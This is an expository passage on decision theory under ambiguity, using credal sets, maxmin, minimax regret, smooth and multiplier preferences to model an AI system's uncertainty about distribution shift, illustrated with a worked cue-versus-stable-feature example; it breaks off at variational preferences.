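# Representing an AI system's uncertainty about its own training distribution with sets of priors

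## Training distributions, distribution shift and sets of priors

A prior is a probability distribution that an agent holds before seeing the relevant evidence. A set of priors is a collection of such distributions that the agent treats as possible without giving them weights. Economists, statisticians and philosophers developed sets of priors for choices where nobody knows the odds. Machine-learning researchers now apply them to a similar problem, in which a system learns from data whose source its designers only partly know, and people then use it on data that may come from another source. A single prior assigns a definite probability to every way the two sources might differ, while a set of priors leaves some of those probabilities open.

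X denotes an input, such as a photograph of a skin lesion, and Y denotes the outcome to predict, or label, such as a diagnosis. The training distribution P is the joint probability distribution of X and Y that produced the system's training data. The deployment distribution Q is the joint distribution of X and Y where the system is used. A distribution shift is a difference between P and Q, and a shift hypothesis is a specific claim about that difference, for instance that patients at the clinic where the system will be used are older than those in the training data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) calls P the "source" and Q the "target", and lets the label vary at random for a given input, which allows for labelling errors and unrecorded causes.

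### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution can be split into P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), how labels depend on inputs. In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The joint distribution can also be split into P(Y), how often each label occurs, and P(X|Y), how inputs are distributed for each label. In a label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, if doctors lower the blood sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes, the same test result can get a different label than before.

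Covariate shift and concept shift differ in how much a designer can repair without new labels. *Imprecise Generalisation* (Muandet, 2025) explains that, under covariate shift, the expected loss in deployment equals the expected loss in training with each example weighted by Q(x)/P(x). The designer needs only unlabelled deployment inputs to estimate this ratio, provided that the training inputs cover every region where deployment inputs fall. Under concept shift, unlabelled inputs don't help because the change is in the labels.

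*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states that meaningful prediction of the deployment labels is not feasible without an assumption about the nature of the shift. Covariate shift and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because they keep the calculations manageable, but critics have found either one alone too narrow for common tasks.

Shifts in inputs and labels can also interact. In *Structured Credal Learning*, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) simulated two labellers who place the boundary between two classes at different points, −1 and +1, and moved a bell-shaped distribution of inputs along the line. Each move changed the input distribution by the same amount, about 0.38 in total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event). But the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and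 labels rose sharply when the inputs were concentrated between the two boundaries, where the labellers disagree. Although the simulation is simple, it shows a general mechanism by which a modest covariate shift can expose ambiguity about labels that affected few training examples.

### What the uncertainty is about, and who holds it

"Uncertainty about the training distribution" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

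One kind of uncertainty is about which process produced the finite training sample. Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026), in *Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the standard setting, in which examples come independently from one unknown P. The learner's ignorance of P is epistemic uncertainty, which more information can reduce, but the outcome would still be random even if P were known. Muandet's lectures include a textbook bound on how much this ignorance can increase the expected loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis that fits the sample best has an expected loss within B√((2 log 2|H| + 2 log 1/δ)/n) of the lowest available, where n is the sample size, |H| the number of hypotheses under consideration and B a bound on the loss. Quadrupling the sample size halves this margin. The uncertainty is normally the designer's, since the designer picks the sample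 and the hypotheses. A system can represent some of it if the designer builds it to do so, for example as an ensemble of networks whose disagreement indicates ignorance.

A system can also be uncertain whether its current input comes from the training distribution at all. The system itself has to represent this uncertainty, because the designer is absent when the input arrives. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) treats this uncertainty as separate from noise in the data and doubt about the model's parameters. For each input, its network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) argues that sets of predictions should widen as inputs move away from the training distribution. It measures width as the gap between the highest and lowest probability of each class, averaged over the classes.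 On increasingly distorted medical images, its method's sets widened as accuracy fell, while those of the baseline methods barely widened.

Another kind of uncertainty is about how the deployment distribution differs from the training distribution. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) call this generalisation uncertainty and argue that collecting more data cannot reduce it. That is true of more data of the same kind, but labelled examples from the deployment site would reduce it. In their example, an engineer trains a medical model on data from European hospitals without knowing whether doctors will use it inside or outside Europe. The engineer has this uncertainty during training, and the doctor, who knows the local patients, has whatever remains of it at deployment. The system itself has it only if its choices depend on several hypotheses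 about where it is deployed.

One of these uncertainties can be low while another is high. Under a pure concept shift, the inputs follow the same distribution as in training but the learned relation no longer holds, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss the shift.

### Expected utility and Ellsberg's urn

The standard way to act under uncertainty uses one prior. For each possible state ω, the agent assigns a probability p(ω) and a utility f(ω), which measures how good the outcome of act f would be in that state. It then picks the act with the highest expected utility, the sum of p(ω)f(ω) over all states. Leonard Savage's axioms, from the 1950s, are the classic argument that a rational agent behaves as if it did this, even when it isn't given the probabilities.

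Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) argued against Savage by describing choices that reasonable people make but that no probabilities fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes his three-colour urn. The urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and the bets pay as follows.

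| Bet | Pays 1 if the marble is | Pays 0 if the marble is |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | blue or yellow |
| II | blue | red or yellow |
| III | red or yellow | blue |
| IV | blue or yellow | red |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the colours. An expected-utility maximizer who prefers I to II must have r > b. One who prefers IV to III must have b + y > r + y, and so b > r. No probabilities satisfy both inequalities, so no single prior fits both choices. A simple explanation is that bets I and IV have known chances of winning, 1/3 and 2/3, while the chances for II and III depend on the unknown mixture. Uncertainty about which distribution is right is called ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty.

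Some experiments have found the urn pattern to be less common than its fame suggests. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain it as a habit from ordinary life, where a person who offers a bet may have rigged it. A suspicious agent with a single prior could then make the same choices. Neither point changes the algebra, which shows that a single prior cannot express a preference for known odds over unknown ones. The urn example does not establish whether a well-designed agent should have that preference.

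### Credal sets

A better description of what the agent knows about the urn is the set of all distributions with r = 1/3, b anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and y = 2/3 − b. This is a credal set, which *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) defines as a closed and convex set of probability distributions. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and a closed set contains its own boundary.

An act now has one expected utility for each member of the set. The lowest is its lower expectation and the highest is its upper expectation. Both are 1/3 for bet I and 2/3 for bet IV. Bet II ranges from 0 to 2/3, and bet III from 1/3 to 1. An agent that ranks the bets by their lower expectations, a rule known as maxmin expected utility, prefers I to II and IV to III, as Ellsberg's subjects did. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so its lowest value always occurs at a corner of the set, which makes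 it easy to calculate. Here the corners are the urn with no blue marbles and the urn with no yellow ones.

In machine learning, the members of the set are candidate deployment distributions. Singh and colleagues list several ways to choose them. The set may include all distributions within some distance of the training data, as in distributionally robust optimization, all mixtures of several training environments, or the distributions that would result from interventions in a causal model. If deployment is known to match training, the set contains only the training distribution P. Venkatesh and colleagues build their set from a list of plausible input distributions, such as different hospitals, and a list of plausible labelling mechanisms, such as different experts. Each pairing of an input distribution with a labelling mechanism is one possible world, and the credal set contains all mixtures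 of these worlds.

### The cue example

In a small numerical example, a system has learned that a cue predicts the right answer. In a medical model, the cue might be a mark that one scanner leaves on its images, if that scanner happened to be used for the sickest patients in the training hospitals. The system can rely on the cue or on a weaker feature whose relation to the answer is stable, such as the look of the tissue. The payoffs depend on whether the correlation between cue and answer seen in training holds in deployment. Let p be the probability that it does.

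| Choice | Correlation holds | Correlation fails | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the cue | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Rely on the stable feature | 6 | 5 | 5 + p |

The two expected payoffs are equal when 10p = 5 + p, which gives p = 5/9, or about 0.56. For a system with the single prior p = 0.9, the expected payoff is 9 from the cue and 5.9 from the stable feature, so the system picks the cue.

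Suppose instead that the set contains every p from 0.5 to 0.9. The cue's expected payoff then ranges from 5 to 9, and the stable feature's from 5.5 to 5.9. The cue has the higher expected payoff if p is above 5/9, and the stable feature does if p is below 5/9. Under the ordering that Singh and colleagues derive from a credal set, the system prefers one option only if that option has the higher expected payoff for every p in the set. It therefore has no preference here and needs another rule to choose between them.

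### The objection from averaging

A Bayesian will object that the set leaves the calculation unfinished. If the system is unsure whether p is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, it should weight those values and average them. Equal weights give a mean of 0.7, and the cue wins by 7 to 5.7. Because the payoffs are linear in p, any other weights with the same mean lead to the same choice. A prior over distributions therefore reduces to a single distribution for this decision.

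Singh and colleagues accept the reduction, which they take from the statistician Peter Walley, and argue from it that a researcher who puts a distribution over deployment distributions has, in effect, gone back to assuming a single known one. This goes slightly too far, because the spread of the weights affects how fast the system updates once deployment data arrive, even though it makes no difference to a single choice.

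The better reply is to ask where the weights come from. In the cue example, the correlation held throughout training, and p concerns what happens afterwards. If the shift hypotheses agree about the training distribution and differ only about deployment, they all give the training sample the same probability, so updating by Bayes' rule doesn't change their weights, however large the sample. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that a definite probability can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence, even for someone who sees their own beliefs clearly. If the weights are left open, every weighted average of the hypotheses remains possible, and together these averages form the credal set again. Venkatesh and colleagues justify their convex sets in the same way, by appealing to an unknown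 mixing distribution.

Ignorance alone does not pick out a prior, because the Bayesian can choose neutral weights in more than one way. Uniform weights on p from 0 to 1 give p a mean of 1/2, and the stable feature wins by 5.5 to 5. Uniform weights on p², the chance that the correlation holds in two independent deployments, are just as neutral. They give p a mean of 2/3, and the cue wins by about 6.7 to 5.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar general argument by Jake Chandler, that a uniform distribution over a quantity is not uniform over its reciprocal, although both quantities describe the same thing.

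Bayesians can answer the objection that a single probability hides how much evidence supports it, because the amount of evidence affects how far new data move the probability. A coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and a coin that nobody has tossed both get probability 0.5, but one more toss will hardly move the estimate for the tested coin and will move the other a good deal. Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, object that averaging hides ignorance of the process behind the data, but they accept that hierarchical Bayesian models, which place priors over priors, can represent that ignorance. If the agent maximizes expected utility, however, these models give it no reason to prefer a single bet on the tested coin to the same bet on the untested one. The dispute is about whether there is such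 a reason.

The set is also partly arbitrary, because somebody chose 0.5 as its lower end. If the lower end were 0.6, every member would favour the cue. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that building a credal set that contains the deployment distribution often relies on assumptions that may not hold in practice. Admitting every p from 0 to 1 avoids choosing the ends, but then the cue's expected payoff ranges from 0 to 10 and the stable feature's from 5 to 6, regardless of the training data.

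## Axiomatic theory: choosing with a set of priors

When the best option depends on which prior in a credal set is used, a system needs a further rule to choose. Decision theorists compare such rules through axioms, which are general conditions on an agent's preferences. A representation theorem shows that preferences satisfy certain axioms exactly when the agent behaves as if it applied a certain formula. Anyone who rejects the formula must therefore reject at least one of the axioms. Much of the debate about sets of priors concerns the independence axiom.

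### The Anscombe-Aumann setting

Most of the theorems use a setting that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. It combines a horse race, whose probabilities are not given, with a roulette wheel, whose probabilities are known. The outcome of the race is the state, for example whether the correlation between cue and answer holds in deployment. An act assigns a roulette lottery to each state. A constant act assigns the same lottery to every state, so its value doesn't depend on the race.

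Lotteries make it possible to mix acts. In every state, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives the agent the outcome of f with probability α and the outcome of g otherwise. In the cue example, a system that flips a fair coin between the cue (which yields 10 or 0) and the stable feature (6 or 5) has an expected payoff of 8 if the correlation holds and 2.5 if it fails.

Under the independence axiom, an agent that prefers f to g also prefers αf + (1 − α)h to αg + (1 − α)h, for every act h and every α strictly between 0 and 1. Anscombe and Aumann proved that this axiom, together with some standard ones, is equivalent to maximizing expected utility with a single prior.

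Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow, shows why someone might give the axiom up. Most subjects prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue. Mixing each of these half and half with a bet on yellow gives one bet that pays half the prize on red or yellow, and a second that pays half the prize on blue or yellow. These are the other two bets in Ellsberg's example at half the stakes, and most subjects prefer the second. The preference reverses because the bet on yellow offsets the ambiguity in the bet on blue. The mixture of blue and yellow has an expected value of 1/3 of the prize for every possible urn, while the mixture of red and yellow can have any expected value from 1/6 to 1/2 of the prize.

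### The Gilboa-Schmeidler theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, objected to the independence axiom because it leaves no room for this kind of hedging, and replaced it with two weaker conditions. The version of the theorem they published in 1989 has six axioms, four of which are standard. First, the agent can rank any two acts, and its ranking is transitive. Second, if it prefers f to g and g to h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse. Third, an act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. Fourth, the agent prefers some act to another.

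The fifth axiom, certainty independence, is the old independence condition restricted to the case where h is a constant act. A constant act cannot hedge because it has the same outcome in every state. Mixing f and g with it rescales their expected utilities and shifts them by the same amount under every prior, so the agent has no reason to reverse its preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary one.

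Under the sixth axiom, uncertainty aversion, an agent that is indifferent between two acts f and g must find any mixture of them at least as good as f. For example, a bet on blue and a bet on yellow each have an expected utility of 0 under their worst prior, but an equal mixture of the two has an expected utility of 1/3 under every prior. An expected-utility maximizer also satisfies the axiom, because it is indifferent between such a mixture and f. The axiom therefore permits a preference for hedging but doesn't require one.

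Let E_P(f) be the expected utility of act f under the distribution P. The theorem sets aside the axiom that rules out universal indifference. It states that the other five, including certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, hold exactly when there are a utility function and a closed, convex set C of priors such that the agent ranks every act f by

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P(f).

This is maxmin expected utility. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of its zero and unit. If the agent strictly prefers some act to another, the set C is also unique.

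The proof derives the set of priors from the axioms. The standard axioms guarantee that each act is as good as some constant act, whose utility can serve as the act's value. Certainty independence implies that adding a constant to an act's utility in every state adds the same constant to its value, and that doubling its utilities doubles its value. Uncertainty aversion then implies that the value of a sum of two acts is at least the sum of their values. A function with these properties is concave, so by a separation theorem, each act has a linear function that equals the value function at that act and is at least as large everywhere else. Each of these linear functions gives the expected utility under one probability distribution, and the value of an act is its lowest expected utility over the set of these distributions. Under full independence, the value of a sum would equal the sum of the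 values, and one prior would be enough.

### Maxmin and its pessimism

Suppose the set for the cue example contains every p from 0.3 to 0.95, where p is the probability that the correlation holds. The expected payoff of the cue is 10p, which ranges from 3 to 9.5. The expected payoff of the stable feature is 5 + p, which ranges from 5.3 to 5.95. Maxmin expected utility selects the stable feature because its lowest expected payoff is 5.3, compared with 3 for the cue.

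Critics object that the rule depends only on the worst prior. If the cue paid 17 instead of 10 when the correlation holds, its expected payoff would run from 5.1 to 16.15, and a maxmin agent would still pick the stable feature because 5.1 is less than 5.3. The choice would also stay the same if the set shrank to the values from 0.3 to 0.31. Both options are worth least at p = 0.3, so in this example a maxmin agent makes the same choice as an expected-utility maximizer who is sure that p is 0.3. The set makes a difference only when the options have different worst priors, as the bets on blue and yellow do.

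Defenders of maxmin can reply that the axioms don't seem excessively pessimistic and that C need not contain every distribution compatible with the evidence. In the theorem, C is derived from the agent's preferences, so an agent that worries less about ambiguity has a smaller C, even if it knows equally little. Whether an observer can separate the effect of the agent's attitude to ambiguity from the effect of its ignorance is a question of identification. This reply works if C describes an agent's behaviour. Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer a second reading, in which C is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem and the theorem supports the minimax criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald. The reply doesn't work for that reading, because the set is fixed before the agent's preferences and the criterion really is pessimistic about it.

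Machine learning mostly follows the second reading. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) connects the theorem to distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model to minimize its worst expected loss over a set of distributions. If utility is the negative of loss, the two formulas are the same. But to justify using the minimum, a designer who starts from a set of plausible deployment distributions must defend the axioms themselves or make the set small enough that its worst member is worth guarding against, because the set was not inferred from behaviour. Some rules soften the minimum by adding a penalty for implausible distributions, an approach that belongs with the theory of misspecification.

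### Alpha-maxmin

A less pessimistic rule, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, averages the worst case and the best case:

V(f) = α · min over P in C of E_P(f) + (1 − α) · max over P in C of E_P(f).

The weight on the worst case, α, lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the rule is maxmin, and at α = 0 the agent evaluates each act by its best case. In the cue example, the cue has value 9.5 − 6.5α and the stable feature has value 5.95 − 0.65α. These are equal when α is 3.55/5.85, or about 0.61, and above that the system picks the stable feature.

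*Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2004) gives axioms for this rule as a special case of a more general model. It keeps certainty independence but drops uncertainty aversion, so an agent can prefer not to hedge. In the urn example, a bet on blue and a bet on yellow are each worth (1 − α) · 2/3, while their equal mixture is worth 1/3 whatever α is. If α is below 1/2, the agent is indifferent between the two bets but prefers either one to the mixture.

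The averaged rule describes people's choices better than strict maxmin does. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets. One asset paid off in a state with a known probability of 1/3, and the other two paid off in states whose separate probabilities the subjects did not know. The best-fitting values of α clustered just above 1/2, the value at which the model reduces to expected utility in that experiment. The model fitted better than a single uniform prior for 42.9% of the subjects, and the uniform prior fitted better for 44.8%. In the cue example, a system with a similar α would probably rely on the cue, because it would switch to the stable feature only at an α of 0.61.

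Those data are weak evidence about how cautious a system should be, because subjects in a laboratory risk small sums and have no reason to think one of the unknown states more likely than the other. The averaged rule also only partly resolves the original complaint. It uses two members of the set instead of one and still leaves out everything between them. An agent that is almost sure that p is near 0.9 but can't rule out 0.3 acts exactly like one that has no idea where p lies between 0.3 and 0.95, as long as both use the same set and the same α.

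### Minimax regret

Regret is the shortfall from the best available option. Under a given prior P, the regret of f is the highest expected utility on the menu M of available acts minus E_P(f). Minimax regret picks the act that minimizes

R(f) = max over P in C of [max over g in M of E_P(g) − E_P(f)].

The cue's regret is largest at p = 0.3, where the stable feature would have gained 5.3 − 3 = 2.3 more. The stable feature's regret is largest at p = 0.95, where the cue would have gained 9.5 − 5.95 = 3.55 more. So minimax regret picks the cue, while maxmin picks the stable feature with the same set of priors. Minimax regret counts missed gains as well as losses, and in this set the largest missed gain is bigger than the largest loss.

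Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, use a version that compares each act with the best act in each state, then takes expectations. In the cue example, the cue falls short by 5 if the correlation fails, and the stable feature falls short by 4 if it holds. The largest expected regrets are 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 for the cue and 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 for the stable feature, so the cue is also the choice under this version. The two versions can lead to different choices, as they would if the lower end of the set were 0.2. When acts are compared with the best act under each prior, the largest regret would be 3.2 for the cue and 3.55 for the stable feature, which still favors the cue. When they are compared with the best act in each state, it would be 4.0 for the cue and 3.8 for the stable feature, which favors the stable feature. The best act in each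 state is a stricter benchmark because no available act is best in both states.

The usual objection to regret is that it depends on the menu of available options. Suppose the system can also do the opposite of what the cue suggests, which yields 0 if the correlation holds and 10 if it fails.

| Option | Expected payoff at p = 0.3 | Expected payoff at p = 0.95 | Largest regret, two options | Largest regret, three options |
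|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the cue | 3 | 9.5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Rely on the stable feature | 5.3 | 5.95 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| Act against the cue | 7 | 0.5 | not available | 9 |

With the extra option, the cue's largest regret rises to 7 − 3 = 4, and minimax regret now selects the stable feature. The system never uses the new option, but adding it changes the choice between the other two. Halpern and Leung give a similar case with a delivery robot that has fallen down a flight of stairs and doesn't know whether one or ten of its cupcakes have broken. It can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or give up some utility to check. Minimax regret selects checking. When they add a gamble with twice the gains and losses of continuing, the rule selects continuing, even though it doesn't select the gamble.

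Regret rules keep a form of independence, but their rankings depend on the menu. Halpern and Leung find that these rules satisfy independence as long as every option on the menu enters the same mixture, because mixing scales all the regrets equally. Maxmin expected utility does not depend on the menu but violates full independence. Under Halpern and Leung's regret rule, an added option can change the ranking only if it is strictly best in some state. An agent that cares about missed opportunities has a reason to accept some dependence on which options were available. For a designer, though, the menu is often the class of models under comparison, and enlarging the class can reverse the ranking of two models already in it. The designer therefore needs to justify the menu as well as the set of priors.

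### Leaving options unranked

The economist Truman Bewley took a different route in 1986. He kept independence and gave up completeness, the requirement that the agent can rank any two acts. Under his unanimity rule, f is at least as good as g only if

E_P(f) ≥ E_P(g) for every P in C.

Singh and colleagues derive essentially this ordering from a credal set. With the wider set, it still leaves the cue and the stable feature unranked, which is different from ranking them as equally good. If the stable feature's payoff were 0.1 higher in both states, an agent who had been indifferent would switch to it, but Bewley's agent would still have no preference.

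A deployed system has to act even when its priors disagree, so unanimity needs a further rule. Bewley proposed inertia, by which the agent keeps its current course until an alternative is better under every prior. That may suit an organization with established procedures, but in the cue example it makes the choice depend on history. Two otherwise identical systems, one relying on the cue and the other on the stable feature, would each continue as before.

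Another way to complete the ranking yields maxmin. Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler showed in 2010 how one set of priors can support both an incomplete ranking and a cautious one. The cautious ranking respects every preference that holds under all the priors, and it favours a constant act over any act that is not at least as good under all of them. The cue is at least as good as a sure payoff under all the priors only if that payoff is at most 3, so the cautious agent values the cue at 3 and, by the same reasoning, the stable feature at 5.3. In this derivation, maxmin's pessimism comes from the assumption that the agent should prefer the constant act whenever the priors disagree. The derivation therefore gives no reason to adopt maxmin to someone who accepts the set of priors but rejects that assumption.

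Levi's rule, E-admissibility, applies to a whole menu. An act f is E-admissible if some P in C makes it best:

E_P(f) ≥ E_P(g) for every g in M.

Both the cue and the stable feature pass this test. With only two options, E-admissibility and unanimity agree except in ties, but with a third option they can disagree. For example, a compromise model might yield 8 if the correlation holds and 2 if it fails, for an expected payoff of 2 + 6p. It beats the stable feature when p is above 0.6 and the cue when p is below 0.5, so neither is unanimously better than it, but it never beats both at the same p. E-admissibility therefore rejects the compromise, while a rule that removes an option only when some other option is unanimously better keeps it.

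Minimax regret chooses that same compromise, whose largest regret is 1.8, against 2.3 for the cue and 3.55 for the stable feature. Levi would object that, whichever prior is right, the agent could have chosen something better. A defender of regret can answer that the agent doesn't know which prior is right and that the compromise is never far from the best. When several acts are E-admissible, Levi picks the one with the highest worst-case payoff. Here that is the stable feature, whose worst payoff is 5, against 0 for the cue.

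### The smooth model

Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a rule in 2005 that uses every member of the set. It puts a weight μ(P) on each prior, as a Bayesian would, but applies a curved function φ to the expected utilities before averaging them:

V(f) = Σ μ(P) · φ(E_P(f)), summed over the priors P.

If φ is linear, the weights combine the priors into a single prior and the rule is expected utility. If φ is concave, a loss in expected utility under one prior lowers an option's value more than an equal gain under another raises it, so the agent is averse to ambiguity. The weights describe the ambiguity the agent perceives, and the curvature of φ describes the agent's attitude towards it.

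For the cue example, we put equal weights on p = 0.3 and p = 0.95 and use φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a larger a means more aversion. The table gives each option's value as the sure payoff that would be equally good.

| Aversion a | Rely on the cue | Rely on the stable feature | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 6.25 | 5.63 | cue |
| 0.1 | 5.73 | 5.62 | cue |
| 0.2 | 5.26 | 5.61 | stable feature |
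| 0.5 | 4.31 | 5.60 | stable feature |
| very large | 3 | 5.3 | stable feature |

The choice switches when a is about 0.12. As a grows without limit, the values approach those of maxmin, so the smooth model covers the range between expected utility and maxmin without ignoring the better priors.

The smooth model's main axiomatic drawback is that it violates certainty independence. At a = 0.2 the system prefers the stable feature. If every payoff is halved, which is equivalent to an equal mixture with a sure payoff of 0, the system prefers the cue, which is then worth 2.87 to the stable feature's 2.81. This reversal may be acceptable, since a system can reasonably be less cautious when less is at stake. A more serious problem is how to justify μ. If the evidence doesn't support weights on the shift hypotheses, μ is as arbitrary as the weights in a Bayesian average, which is the problem the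 set of priors was supposed to avoid. If the evidence does support them, the system still needs a reason to use a curved φ instead of an ordinary average.

### The boundary of the set

All of these rules except the smooth model treat a prior as either in the set or out of it. Halpern and Leung point out that this sharp boundary between possible and impossible distributions creates a problem similar to one with single priors. If the delivery robot gives the two hypotheses equal probability, checking maximizes expected utility. If it gives ten broken cupcakes a probability of 0.51, going back is best, and if it gives one broken cupcake a probability of 0.51, continuing is best. The robot has no evidence that favours any of these numbers.

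The cue example has the same sensitivity. A maxmin agent switches to the cue when the lower end of its interval passes 5/9, and an expected-utility maximizer switches when its single p passes the same value. Replacing p with an interval still requires an arbitrary choice, now of the interval's lower end.

Sets of priors still have an advantage when the evidence supports a bound but not a single value. A hospital may have good records showing that the correlation held in at least 30% of comparable deployments, but no evidence that favours 0.7 over 0.8. The designer can then use the records to defend 0.3 as the lower end of the interval and doesn't have to defend any particular value above it. Without such evidence the objection still applies, because the end of the interval is as much a guess as a single prior would be.

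Halpern and Leung propose weighting the priors, so that a doubtful prior can stay in the set but count for less. Each prior P has a weight w(P) between 0 and 1, and at least one prior has weight 1. The agent minimizes its largest weighted expected regret, the maximum over P of w(P) times the expected regret under P. Suppose the designer of the cue system is unsure whether to add p = 0.2 to the interval from 0.3 to 0.95. If 0.2 has weight 1, the cue's largest weighted regret is 4.0 and the stable feature's is 3.8, so the agent chooses the stable feature. If 0.2 has weight 0.9, the cue's largest weighted regret falls to 3.6 and the agent chooses the cue.

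These weights need not add up to 1, and the agent doesn't use them to average the priors into one. But they are exact numbers too, and here the choice changes at a weight of 0.95. Halpern and Leung answer that data can set the weights, with priors that predicted the observations badly getting lower ones. That works when the observations bear on the question, but training data don't if the shift hypotheses differ only about deployment.

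Brian Hill, who works on decision theory and its philosophy, suggests that the set should depend on what is at stake. In his proposal the agent has a nested family of sets, each containing the next smaller one. The smaller sets represent beliefs that the agent holds with less confidence, because they exclude more priors. For a decision with stakes s, the agent applies maxmin to a set C(s), and higher stakes call for a larger set:

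V(f) = min over P in C(s) of E_P(f).

In the cue example, the system might use the interval from 0.6 to 0.8 when it sorts old images for an archive, and the interval from 0.3 to 0.95 when it recommends treatment. For the archive, the cue has the higher minimum expected utility, at 6 compared with 5.6 for the stable feature. For treatment, with utilities measured in units suited to that decision, the stable feature has the higher minimum, again at 5.3 compared with 3 for the cue.

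The proposal partly addresses the objection that the agent is paranoid, because the agent considers remote priors only when the stakes are high. It also lets the designer reason about how much confidence a given decision requires, not just where to draw a single boundary. But it gives up certainty independence, since mixing two acts with a constant can lower the stakes and so shrink the set. The designer must also choose the family of sets and a way to measure stakes. The measure of stakes is especially hard to choose under distribution shift, because many small decisions can depend on the same correlation. If a system relies on the cue in a thousand cases and treats each one as minor, a single failure of the correlation affects all thousand.

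## Axiomatic theory: allowing for models that are all wrong

Maxmin expected utility, minimax regret and the other rules for sets of priors assume that the set contains the right distribution. If a designer lists every p from 0.3 to 0.95 for the cue example but the correlation holds in 10% of deployments, these rules don't protect the system. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) uses "ambiguity" for uncertainty about which listed distribution is correct, assuming that one of them is. Misspecification is the possibility that none of the listed distributions is correct.

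A designer could rule out misspecification by listing every conceivable distribution, but maxmin's choices would then not depend on the training data. The rules below also admit every distribution, but they add a penalty that is larger for less plausible distributions.

### The multiplier rule

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed such a rule in 2001, building on work in control theory. The agent has a best guess q, called the reference distribution, but doesn't fully trust it. It values an act f by

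V(f) = min over all P of [E_P(f) + θ · R(P‖q)].

Here R(P‖q) is the relative entropy of P with respect to q, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

R(P‖q) = Σ P(ω) log(P(ω)/q(ω)), summed over the states ω.

The relative entropy of P with respect to q is zero when P equals q and positive otherwise. It is infinite if P gives any probability to a state that has probability zero under q. Strzalecki (2008) explains in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* that θ measures how much the agent trusts the reference q. A large θ penalizes departures from q heavily, and at θ = ∞ the agent maximizes expected utility under q.

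The minimum has a closed form. Let f(ω) be the utility of the act in state ω, and let Z be the expectation of e^(−f/θ) under q. Define a new distribution by

P*(ω) = q(ω) · e^(−f(ω)/θ) / Z.

This distribution moves probability from states where the act does well to states where it does badly. Taking logarithms gives f(ω) = −θ log(P*(ω)/q(ω)) − θ log Z. Substituting this for f in the expression to be minimized gives

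E_P(f) + θ · R(P‖q) = θ · R(P‖P*) − θ log Z.

Only the first term on the right depends on P. It is never negative, and it is zero when P = P*. The minimum is therefore

V(f) = −θ log E_q[e^(−f/θ)],

and P* is the worst-case distribution for that act.

In the cue example, let the reference probability that the correlation holds be 0.9. At θ = 2, the cue's value is −2 log(0.9e^(−5) + 0.1), or about 4.49. The stable feature's value is −2 log(0.9e^(−3) + 0.1e^(−2.5)), or about 5.87.

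| θ | Value of the cue | Value of the stable feature | Worst-case p for the cue | Worst-case p for the stable feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.49 | 5.87 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 7.53 | 5.89 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 8.41 | 5.90 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| very large | 9 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The choice switches from the stable feature to the cue when θ is about 2.85. Each option has its own worst-case probability that the correlation holds, which moves further from the reference the more the option can lose. The stable feature loses only 1 if the correlation fails, so its worst-case probability stays close to 0.9. The cue loses 10, so its worst-case probability falls to about 0.06 at θ = 2.

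The agent values the cue at 4.49, which is the expected payoff under the distribution with probability 0.06 (0.57) plus the penalty (3.92). The penalty therefore makes the valuation much less pessimistic than the expected payoff alone, even though 0.06 is far below the best guess of 0.9.

### Variational preferences

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, gave axioms for a broader class of rules:

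V(f) = min over all P of [E_P(f) + c(P)].

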